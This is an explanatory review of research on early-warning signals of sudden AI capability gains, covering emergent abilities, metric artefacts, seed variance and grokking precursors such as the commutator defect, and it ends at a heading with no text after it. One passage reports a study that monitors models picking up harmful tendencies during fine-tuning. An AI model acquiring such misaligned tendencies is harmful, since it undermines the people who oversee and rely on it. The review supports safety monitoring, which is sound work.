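# Early-warning indicators of sudden capability gains in AI systems: what has been tried and how reliable it is

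## What is a sudden capability gain, and what counts as a warning of one?

An early-warning indicator of a sudden capability gain is a measurement that changes before an AI system becomes able to do something new, early enough for people to act. A capability is what a system can do on a defined class of tasks at a stated level of success, such as adding three-digit numbers correctly four times out of five. A gain is sudden when the capability rises much more steeply than before, relative to training steps, model size or calendar time. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

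### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random, and nobody sets them by hand. Programmers specify only the learning procedure, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They discover what the model can do after it has been trained.

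At each training step, the model receives a new batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely.

The training loss is the average error over these predictions. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and zero when p is one. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which they can test later or use to resume the run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

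A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or data. In its simplest form it is a power law, L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to earlier models. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Developers fit the line to small, cheap models and use it to predict the loss of a large one before training it.

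Loss covers all kinds of text at once, so researchers measure a single ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable capabilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compares these two kinds of measurement. It reports that loss on a broad sample of text follows the fitted line with only tiny deviations across several orders of magnitude, and that scores on many tasks improve on average as loss falls, but that particular capabilities arrive less predictably.

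Their clearest case is arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI published in 2020. Accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. On a multiple-choice benchmark of language understanding where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. For a set of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as size roughly doubled, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

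GPT-3 had no model sizes between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell how steeply scores rose within that range. Researchers also disagree about how much of the abruptness comes from the way the tasks are scored. Either way, the smaller models' addition scores gave a developer in 2020 little indication of how the largest model would perform.

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while it gains a capability abruptly, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill is needed to predict one token in 10,000, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5 when the model acquires it. The average loss then falls by 0.00045, which is too small to notice on a curve near 2.

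Ganguli and colleagues point out that a predictable return on compute makes it easier for companies to justify a large training run, even though developers do not know which particular abilities, including harmful ones, the model will gain.

### Four places where a jump can show

A sudden gain can appear within a single training run. The standard example is the induction head, a component of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the models that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. In that narrow window, the models also became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text, but the loss curve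 showed only a small bump.

GPT-3's gain in addition is a jump between model sizes. To measure this kind of jump, researchers compare finished models and plot performance against the number of parameters or compute.

Gains between successive releases are measured over time. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions on benchmark scores, and CSET reports that the forecasts made in 2021 fell far short of what language models achieved on certain tasks by 2022. Forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. Releases are harder to compare than model sizes because developers change the data, the training methods and the way a model runs at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers had widely adopted inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computation on each answer. A gain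 from this method would not show up on a chart of model size.

Finally, a capability can jump after training, with no change to the model's parameters, when somebody finds a better way to bring it out, a process researchers call elicitation. For example, asking a model to "think step by step", a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, can make it much better at mathematical tasks. Sometimes nobody had looked for the ability before. Ganguli and colleagues gave a general language model of 52 billion parameters descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score built for that purpose. Both are unreliable, and the model's errors were racially biased.

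A signal that warns of one of these jumps does not by itself warn of the others. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) examined five training runs from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. The models ranged from 70 to 410 million parameters, and all of them learned to copy repeated sequences at about the same point, roughly 2.1 billion tokens into training. Each model gained the ability suddenly, but comparing them by size just after that point would have shown no jump, because all of them already had it. Jumps from elicitation are even more separate, because no measurement during training can account for a prompting technique that someone invents a year later.

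### What people would do with the notice

Advance warning gives people time to test a system, secure it and decide what to do with it. Testing is slow, and according to CSET, it took almost a year after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 to design and carry out trials of whether the model helped people plan biological weapons (it did not seem to). Securing a model means protecting its parameters from theft and limiting who may use which functions. The decision may be to continue the training run, pause it, or release the model in a restricted form. CSET gives the example of a model suddenly becoming able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would leave too little time for any of these steps.

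Frequent testing during a training run is an imperfect substitute for a warning signal, because each test measures only the current checkpoint. Barez and colleagues argue that if a small amount of further training can bring in a new capability, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. A model that shows no dangerous capability 90% of the way through the run could still gain one in the last 10%.

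### Alarms, lead time and false alarms

In a hypothetical training run of 10,000 steps, the capability of interest is solving at least half of a fixed set of problems. The event is the model first doing so, at step 9,000. Researchers track two signals during the run, with a threshold for each that they set before it began. A signal raises an alarm when it first crosses its threshold. One does so at step 7,500 and the other at step 8,950.

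Lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm:

- for the first signal, 9,000 − 7,500 = 1,500 steps;
- for the second, 9,000 − 8,950 = 50 steps.

If a step takes 30 seconds, the first alarm gives twelve and a half hours of warning and the second gives 25 minutes. The second signal is a nowcast, which detects the event more or less as it happens. The first can support a forecast, though a full forecast also includes a predicted time, such as "between steps 8,700 and 9,300". A signal that appears only after the capability has arrived has missed the event.

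How much notice people get also depends on how often they check. If the developer computes both signals only at checkpoints, every 1,000 steps, it sees the first alarm at step 8,000, which leaves 1,000 steps of notice. It sees the second at step 9,000, when the capability itself appears.

A signal's lead time means little without its false-alarm rate. A signal that fires at step 1 of every run would have 8,999 steps of lead time in this example and would never miss an event, but it would be useless because it fires whether or not the capability appears. Researchers therefore also need negative runs, in which the capability never appears. Any alarm in such a run is false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs with an alarm. If the first signal fires in 2 of 20 negative runs, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

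The definition of the event also needs a fixed score threshold. Howe initially set the threshold at half of each run's maximum score, but a single outlier late in one run made this definition fail. Such a threshold also could not be used during a run, because the maximum is unknown until the run ends.

Howe's experiments showed a contrast much like the one between the two invented signals. He trained 30 small language models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. The ability to copy repeated sequences arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A component that forms earlier inside the network preceded it by a median of 975 steps, while the best threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, preceded it by a median of only 50 steps. Both signals ranked the runs from earliest to latest arrival equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977,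 where 1 is a perfect match. Scoring the signals on that correlation alone would therefore have missed the difference in how much warning they gave.

Two studies of unwanted behaviour, rather than capability gains, show the same difference. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that pick up harmful tendencies during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In the 24 runs where the monitor raised an alarm and the model crossed the danger line, the median lead was zero steps: 4 alarms came before the crossing, 16 coincided with it and 4 came after. The monitor also raised five alarms at checkpoints that were still below the line. The paper counts these as false positives, although all five came in runs that later crossed it. They would count as early warnings if alarms were scored by run instead of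 by checkpoint, so readers need to know which method was used to interpret a false-alarm figure.

The other study, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), covers a much shorter timescale, within a single response. It looked at language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. Checking only whether a response has reached the limit separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it gives no warning because the check fires on the last token. Monitors of the network's internal activity gave some warning on two of the three models, with a median first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On the third, the median first alarm came after the loop had started.

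In all these studies, the researchers could compare each alarm with an event they had already recorded. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations of an internal change preceding a change in behaviour are retrospective in this way. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply that measure to saved checkpoints from earlier in training. This can establish that a precursor existed, but using the precursor as a warning in a live run requires knowing beforehand which quantity to watch and what value should raise the alarm.

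## Why do some capabilities appear suddenly, and how much of this comes from measurement?

Whether a jump in capability can be foreseen depends on what causes it. If scores jump only because the scoring is crude, a better metric should show the capability improving gradually. If something inside the model changes abruptly, developers have to look for signs of that change, and there may not be any.

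### Emergent abilities

Most of this debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of performance against training compute, the score stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

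"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes many of its examples from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On BIG-Bench's arithmetic tasks, the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped as GPT-3's had, but only at 68 billion parameters. The paper also lists Gopher's jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 beat guessing only at 175 billion parameters. Some techniques also worked only at scale, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters.

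Experts can misread a score that stays flat as models grow. GPT-3 failed at every size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture and training objective might be the reason, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on how developers train the model. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. A threshold measured on one family of models may therefore be wrong for another.

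Their definition does not specify how steep the rise must be. It also depends on the test. In practice, an ability counts as "not present" when the score is indistinguishable from guessing, so a coarse test can miss a weak ability.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argue that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. They start from a model family whose loss per token falls smoothly, as a power law in the number of parameters. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the probability of getting that token right is p = exp(−ℓ). If an answer is k tokens long and every token must be correct, the probability of success is about p^k.

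For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, but the share of perfect answers rises almost eightfold. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the curves the formula produces look like the published ones.

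The size of the test matters too. A model in the first row gets one answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and found that performance improved gradually with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

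"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results because most other model families could not be queried. More than 92% of the abilities on an earlier list of emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model's top choice was correct. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

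Their experiments with image models are more direct, because they created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

These results show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that every jump arises this way. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper claims only that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

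### When the whole answer is what matters

People often need every part of an answer to be correct. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails, and so does a program with one wrong line. For someone who depends on ten-token answers, the rise from 11% to 82% is a real change in what the model can do for them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but grows steadily under a finer one. For early warning, it matters more that the finer metric changes first than whether the ability is called emergent.

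A finer metric has to measure progress on the task itself. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the sum 10 + 11. Token edit distance treats the answers 22 and 11 as equally good because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

The same metric, edit distance, worked poorly on a BIG-Bench task in which models unscramble words. According to *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), edit distance improved with scale at first and then levelled off, while exact-match accuracy jumped. Edit distance also failed to separate easy questions from hard ones and correlated only weakly with exact match, so it would have been a poor basis for forecasting exact-match accuracy.

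Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They could not use this improvement to predict the scale at which the scores would rise, though it is the kind of hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model picks one option and there is no long answer to get wrong.

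### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Another reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to match a larger model's loss scored about the same.

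On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also began to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, started falling earlier, but they argue that this early fall did not reflect any knowledge of the subjects.

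On a four-option exam where each option is equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress. Du and colleagues suspect that this kind of improvement without learning explains how Schaeffer and colleagues made some of LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on those tasks, but their estimate depends on a guess about how the published scores were normalised.

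*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a study of much smaller models, supports the link with loss. Larger models learned to recall an earlier sequence after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but the different sizes mostly learned it at about the same loss. The smallest model was an exception on one measure.

If such a threshold is stable, it can serve as a warning, because developers can forecast loss before a run and estimate when a new model will reach 2.2 and begin to improve on these exams. But the 2.2 figure came from models that had already crossed the threshold, and it applies only to that training text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Du and colleagues caution that losses on different training texts are not directly comparable. They did not test the mathematics benchmarks with continuous metrics, and they could not confirm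 the threshold with either of the two outside model families they examined.

The same loss can also correspond to different abilities when training changes. Wei and colleagues cite a case in which a short extra stage of training with a different objective produced emergent performance on several BIG-Bench tasks. A developer watching only for the loss at which an ability appeared before could miss such a gain.

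In some cases, a small model cannot do the task at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has enough layers, the stages that process its input in sequence. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. Researchers can predict which models will fail when they know how many layers a task needs, but they don't know this for most practical tasks.

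### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice tests pose a separate problem, because the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For each question, they checked how closely the result of each step in turning those probabilities into a score tracked training compute.

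The calculation starts with the log probability the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next. It then compares that probability with those of the other listed options and gives the model a point if the correct option's is the highest.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the first quantity had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the comparison with the other options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore the correlation lost in the comparison.

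Knowing the probability a model gives the correct option is not always enough to predict its score on a multiple-choice question, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has 0.6 and the others have zero, it answers incorrectly.

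Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change one answer without causing an opposite change elsewhere. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tend to rise together as compute grows, since larger models put less probability on text that isn't one of the options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question. They leave open whether this would work, since those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct option is the same.

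A smooth, predictable measurement can still give little warning of when a capability will appear. The probability of the correct answer may rise for a long time before it exceeds that of a plausible mistake. Du and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work that found smooth progress on BIG-Bench but measured only the correct options.

### Skills that multiply

Some tasks need several skills at once. Suppose a model must apply three skills correctly to complete a task. If it applies each one correctly half the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 12.5% of the time. At 90% on each skill, it completes the task 73% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-token answer, but here each factor is a skill that researchers can test separately.

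For *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, on pictures built from a few simple concepts. They then tested it on combinations missing from the training set. The model first memorised its training pictures and then learned to produce new combinations, beginning with those closest to what it had seen. The ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly because progress on each concept multiplied the effect of progress on the others.

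If this explanation is right, scores on the component skills should rise before the score on the whole task, giving outsiders an early sign they can measure. A developer worried about a model carrying out a cyberattack could test separately whether the model can find a vulnerability, write code to exploit it and avoid detection. The developer would need to watch the weakest skill most closely, because the model cannot succeed at the whole task more often than it succeeds at that skill.

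It is hard to know the components in advance. Okawa and colleagues designed their own concepts, but a real task may depend on a skill that nobody thought to test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mention a related hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that training data consists of many small, separate subtasks, which a network learns one by one. If so, a capability could appear when the model learns the last subtask that the capability requires, and a test suite that left out that subtask would give no warning.

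### Structure in the data

Lubana and colleagues propose that performance can jump when a model learns a general structure that several narrower tasks depend on. They call a capability emergent only if, at the same point in training, performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the model learns a relevant structure. For example, a model that learns English grammar should improve at every task that requires grammatical sentences.

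To test this, they trained models on an artificial language with two such structures. One is a grammar that determines word order. The other is a set of rules about which things can have which properties. For example, a man can be tall and walk, but a telephone cannot walk. The models' performance on narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once they had learned these structures.

The researchers explain the timing with percolation, the mathematics of how networks become connected. In the simplest case, one adds links at random between many points. While the points have fewer than one link each on average, they form only small, separate clusters. Once the average passes one, a single large cluster appears abruptly and grows quickly, even though the links are still added one at a time. The cluster contains about 58% of the points at an average of 1.5 links and about 80% at two.

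The percolation model represents things and properties in the artificial language as points, and links each thing to the properties it can have. It predicted how the onset of the capability would shift when the researchers changed the structure of the data. It can therefore support a forecast before training, but only if someone can describe the structure the AI model will learn. For ordinary text, researchers would first have to work out which structure matters.

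A precursor can also be measured during training. In physics, an order parameter tracks the formation of a structure, such as the regular arrangement of particles when a liquid freezes. Lubana and colleagues suggest building similar tests for neural networks, which might predict when a separate training run will improve on a whole group of tasks. The warning could be short, though, because in their experiments the structure and task performance changed at about the same point. A test that registers only the completed structure would be a nowcast. An earlier warning would need a measure of partial progress, such as how close the network is to its connection threshold.

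Their models were rarely trained on the same example twice. Their case therefore differs from grokking, in which a model generalises long after memorising its training data.

### Chance differences between runs

Developers usually train one model of each size, so chance can make a smooth trend look like a jump. Training runs with otherwise identical settings can differ in their random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. Howe's 30 small models all learned to copy repeated sequences, but at somewhat different training steps. On other tasks, the seed can determine whether a model of a given size learns the ability.

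Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained many models of each size to add numbers, using different random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. Performance could jump sharply or rise smoothly with size, depending on which seed the researchers followed.

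A made-up example shows how often this could happen. Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% for four increasing model sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. In 71% of cases, the results show a single clean switch from failure to success. In another 25%, a larger model fails at something a smaller one could do. The developer would need to train many models of each size to see the smooth trend.

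The useful early sign that a larger model will learn a skill is therefore the share of small training runs that learn it. If 3 out of 10 small runs succeed, a larger model may well succeed too. Measuring that share requires repeated training, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest. The result is also only a probability, so it can't predict with certainty what a particular large run will do.

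Sudden gains within a training run may come from changes inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Capabilities appeared sharply when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed, which determine the earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Researchers can measure these patterns, but they give no early warning if they form at the same time as the capability.

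### Training on the test task

Scores can also jump because developers train models on practice material that resembles a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems, even if it doesn't include the actual test questions. The model may gain a real skill, or it may mainly learn what kind of answer the test expects. If newer or larger models receive more of this practice, their scores can jump for reasons that have little to do with scale. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that this practice distorts both comparisons between models and claims about emergence.

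Here the precursor is in the training data, and the developer can check it before the run starts by counting how much of it resembles the test. Outsiders usually can't see the data, but they can reduce the effect of unequal preparation by giving every model the same practice before testing it. If a jump between two models then disappears, the smaller model's lower score was probably due more to a lack of practice with the task than to a lack of the underlying ability.

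### Using a finer metric as a warning

A suitable finer metric, where one exists, is the easiest early signal to obtain, because developers can compute it from models and test questions they already have. Suppose each new model in a family halves the loss per token on ten-token answers, starting from 0.69. The first two models get only 0.1% and 3% of answers entirely right, so they seem to fail almost completely. But before training the third and fourth models, a developer could use the formula from the table to predict that they will get 18% and 42% right if the trend in loss continues.

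The forecast depends on the loss continuing to fall at the same rate and on errors being roughly independent. It also requires a test for the capability, which won't exist if nobody expected the capability. When scores are stuck at zero, researchers can look for finer-grained evidence by sampling many answers to each question, or by fine-tuning small models on the task, as in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024).

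A finer metric cannot detect some jumps in advance. The models trained by Du and colleagues showed no progress on MMLU while their loss was above 2.2, even in the probability they gave the correct option. A model with too few layers for the retrieval problem cannot solve it, no matter how finely its answers are scored. And when success depends on the random seed, even perfect measurements of every smaller model give a developer only a probability that the next one will have the capability, so the developer has to look for signs of it while that model is training.

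## What comes before delayed generalisation in small models?

Testing a warning signal requires many training runs, some with a sudden gain and some without, which is practical with small networks. Most of these experiments study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts answering new questions correctly only much later.

### Grokking in modular addition

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI described delayed generalisation in *Grokking* (2022). One of their tasks was modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 97. For 60 + 50 the answer is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. The numbers 0 to 96 form 9,409 ordered pairs. The researchers trained the network on some of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

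In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with 20% of the pairs as training data. The network answered all of those correctly after about 500 steps, but stayed close to guessing on the other pairs for thousands of steps. Its accuracy on them then rose quickly to nearly 100%, at step 14,360 on average over ten random seeds.

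When a network is on the plateau after memorising its training data, its loss and accuracy look much the same whether it will grok in 1,000 steps or never. The training loss is already close to zero and can hardly fall further. The test loss does not fall either, because the memorised answers, which are useless for new pairs, still dominate the network's output.

Most of these experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A common explanation of grokking is that a model can produce the right answers with smaller parameters by using a general rule than by memorising them, so weight decay gradually favours the rule.

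### Hidden progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to tell whether the number of ones at a few positions in a string of bits was odd or even, without telling them which positions mattered. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped. But the parameters attached to the right positions had been growing steadily before the jump, so the networks were making gradual progress rather than searching at random.

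Nanda, Chan and colleagues made such progress measurable for grokking in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on addition modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The trained network represents numbers as waves that repeat every 113, so 0 and 113 count as the same number. It combines the waves for two numbers a and b into waves for a + b, and uses only five frequencies.

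For each pair, the network gives every possible answer a score. A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of waves in a and b. To compute the restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, then recalculate the loss. This measures how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. To compute the excluded loss, they delete only those waves and recalculate the loss on the training pairs. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

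Memorisation ended at about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Over the next 8,000 epochs, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after about epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

These measures cannot give early warning in a new run because they rely on five frequencies that the researchers found by analysing the fully trained network. A network trained from a different random seed learns different frequencies.

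Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no such knowledge. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), they report that runs that later grok tend to show slow oscillations of the loss in the first epochs. They detect these by applying a Fourier transform to the early learning curve and measuring the strength of its low frequencies. Researchers may be able to use this signal to identify runs worth continuing, but not to predict when the gain will come.

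### Taking two training steps in both orders

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes a signal called the commutator defect, which also requires no knowledge of the algorithm. The method takes two small random samples of the training data, called mini-batches A and B. It makes one training step on A and then one on B, then returns to the same starting point and makes the two steps in the reverse order.

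Let θ₀ be the current parameters and η the step size, which Xu sets at 0.001. The gradients g_A and g_B give the direction in which the loss on each batch increases fastest, and how fast. The two end points are:

θ_AB = θ₀ − η·g_A(θ₀) − η·g_B(θ₀ − η·g_A(θ₀))

θ_BA = θ₀ − η·g_B(θ₀) − η·g_A(θ₀ − η·g_B(θ₀))

The defect D is the distance between them, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖ · ‖η·g_B‖)

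If the gradients don't change as the parameters move, the order of the steps doesn't matter and D is zero. If they do change, because the loss surface is curved, the two orders usually end at different points. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 1, with a step size of 0.1 and gradients g_A = θ and g_B = 3(θ − 2). The order A, B ends at 1.23 and the order B, A ends at 1.17, a distance of 0.06. The step lengths from the starting point are 0.1 and 0.3, so D is 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 2.

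The defect also grows when gradients shrink. With g_A = θ − 0.9 and g_B = 3(θ − 1.1), the curvature is the same but both gradients at θ = 1 are ten times smaller, and D rises to 20. Gradients on the training data usually shrink once a network has memorised it. A rising defect may therefore partly reflect memorisation, which happens whether or not the network later groks.

Xu measures the defect every 100 to 500 steps and takes the median over five pairs of batches. The alarm fires the first time this median is above 20 and also more than ten times its baseline. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements.

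Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network learns from 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network learns from only 50 strings of parentheses to output how many parentheses are open at each position. For "(())", the correct output is 1, 2, 1, 0.

On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm preceded grokking by 800 to 112,000 steps in 11 of them and never fired in the twelfth. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. The paper's run-by-run table shows an alarm before grokking in all 15, with leads of 200 to 65,000 steps, but the table's caption and the fitted curve include only 14.

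### Does the lead time follow a law?

Xu fits the lead time Δt to a power law in the step at which the model groks, t:

- for SCAN, Δt = 0.149 · t^1.180;
- for Dyck, Δt = 0.239 · t^1.132.

An exponent above 1 means runs that take longer to grok get proportionally more warning. At the lowest learning rate on SCAN, the alarm fired at step 3,000 and the model grokked at step 115,000.

However, the exponent is weak evidence that the defect tracks the approach of grokking, because an alarm that always went off at step 700, without measuring anything, would produce the same pattern. If grokking occurred at step t, the alarm's lead time would be t − 700, which also grows faster than in proportion to t. This alarm would have preceded all 12 cases of grokking on SCAN, while the defect preceded 11. The fitted law also fails for long runs. For the SCAN model that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a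 lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

The timing of the alarm also doesn't closely predict when a model will grok. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one model grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three Dyck runs, all at another learning rate, it went off at step 200, and the models grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

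Those dates depend on Xu's definition of the event as test accuracy of at least 98% in three consecutive tests. In a second analysis with the same seeds and learning rate, Xu uses a threshold of 95%, and the three Dyck models grok at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000. Their average lead falls from about 4,700 steps to 800. Most of the longer lead was the time the models took to go from good accuracy to stable, nearly perfect accuracy.

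Xu also altered the training. Suppressing the part of each update that lay outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on every task. Adding noise that raised the defect sped up grokking on SCAN and Dyck but had no effect in modular arithmetic. The paper reports a 32% speed-up on SCAN over the fastest unaltered run, but its step counts, 8,500 against 9,500, imply about 11%.

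### What the defect does in runs that never grok

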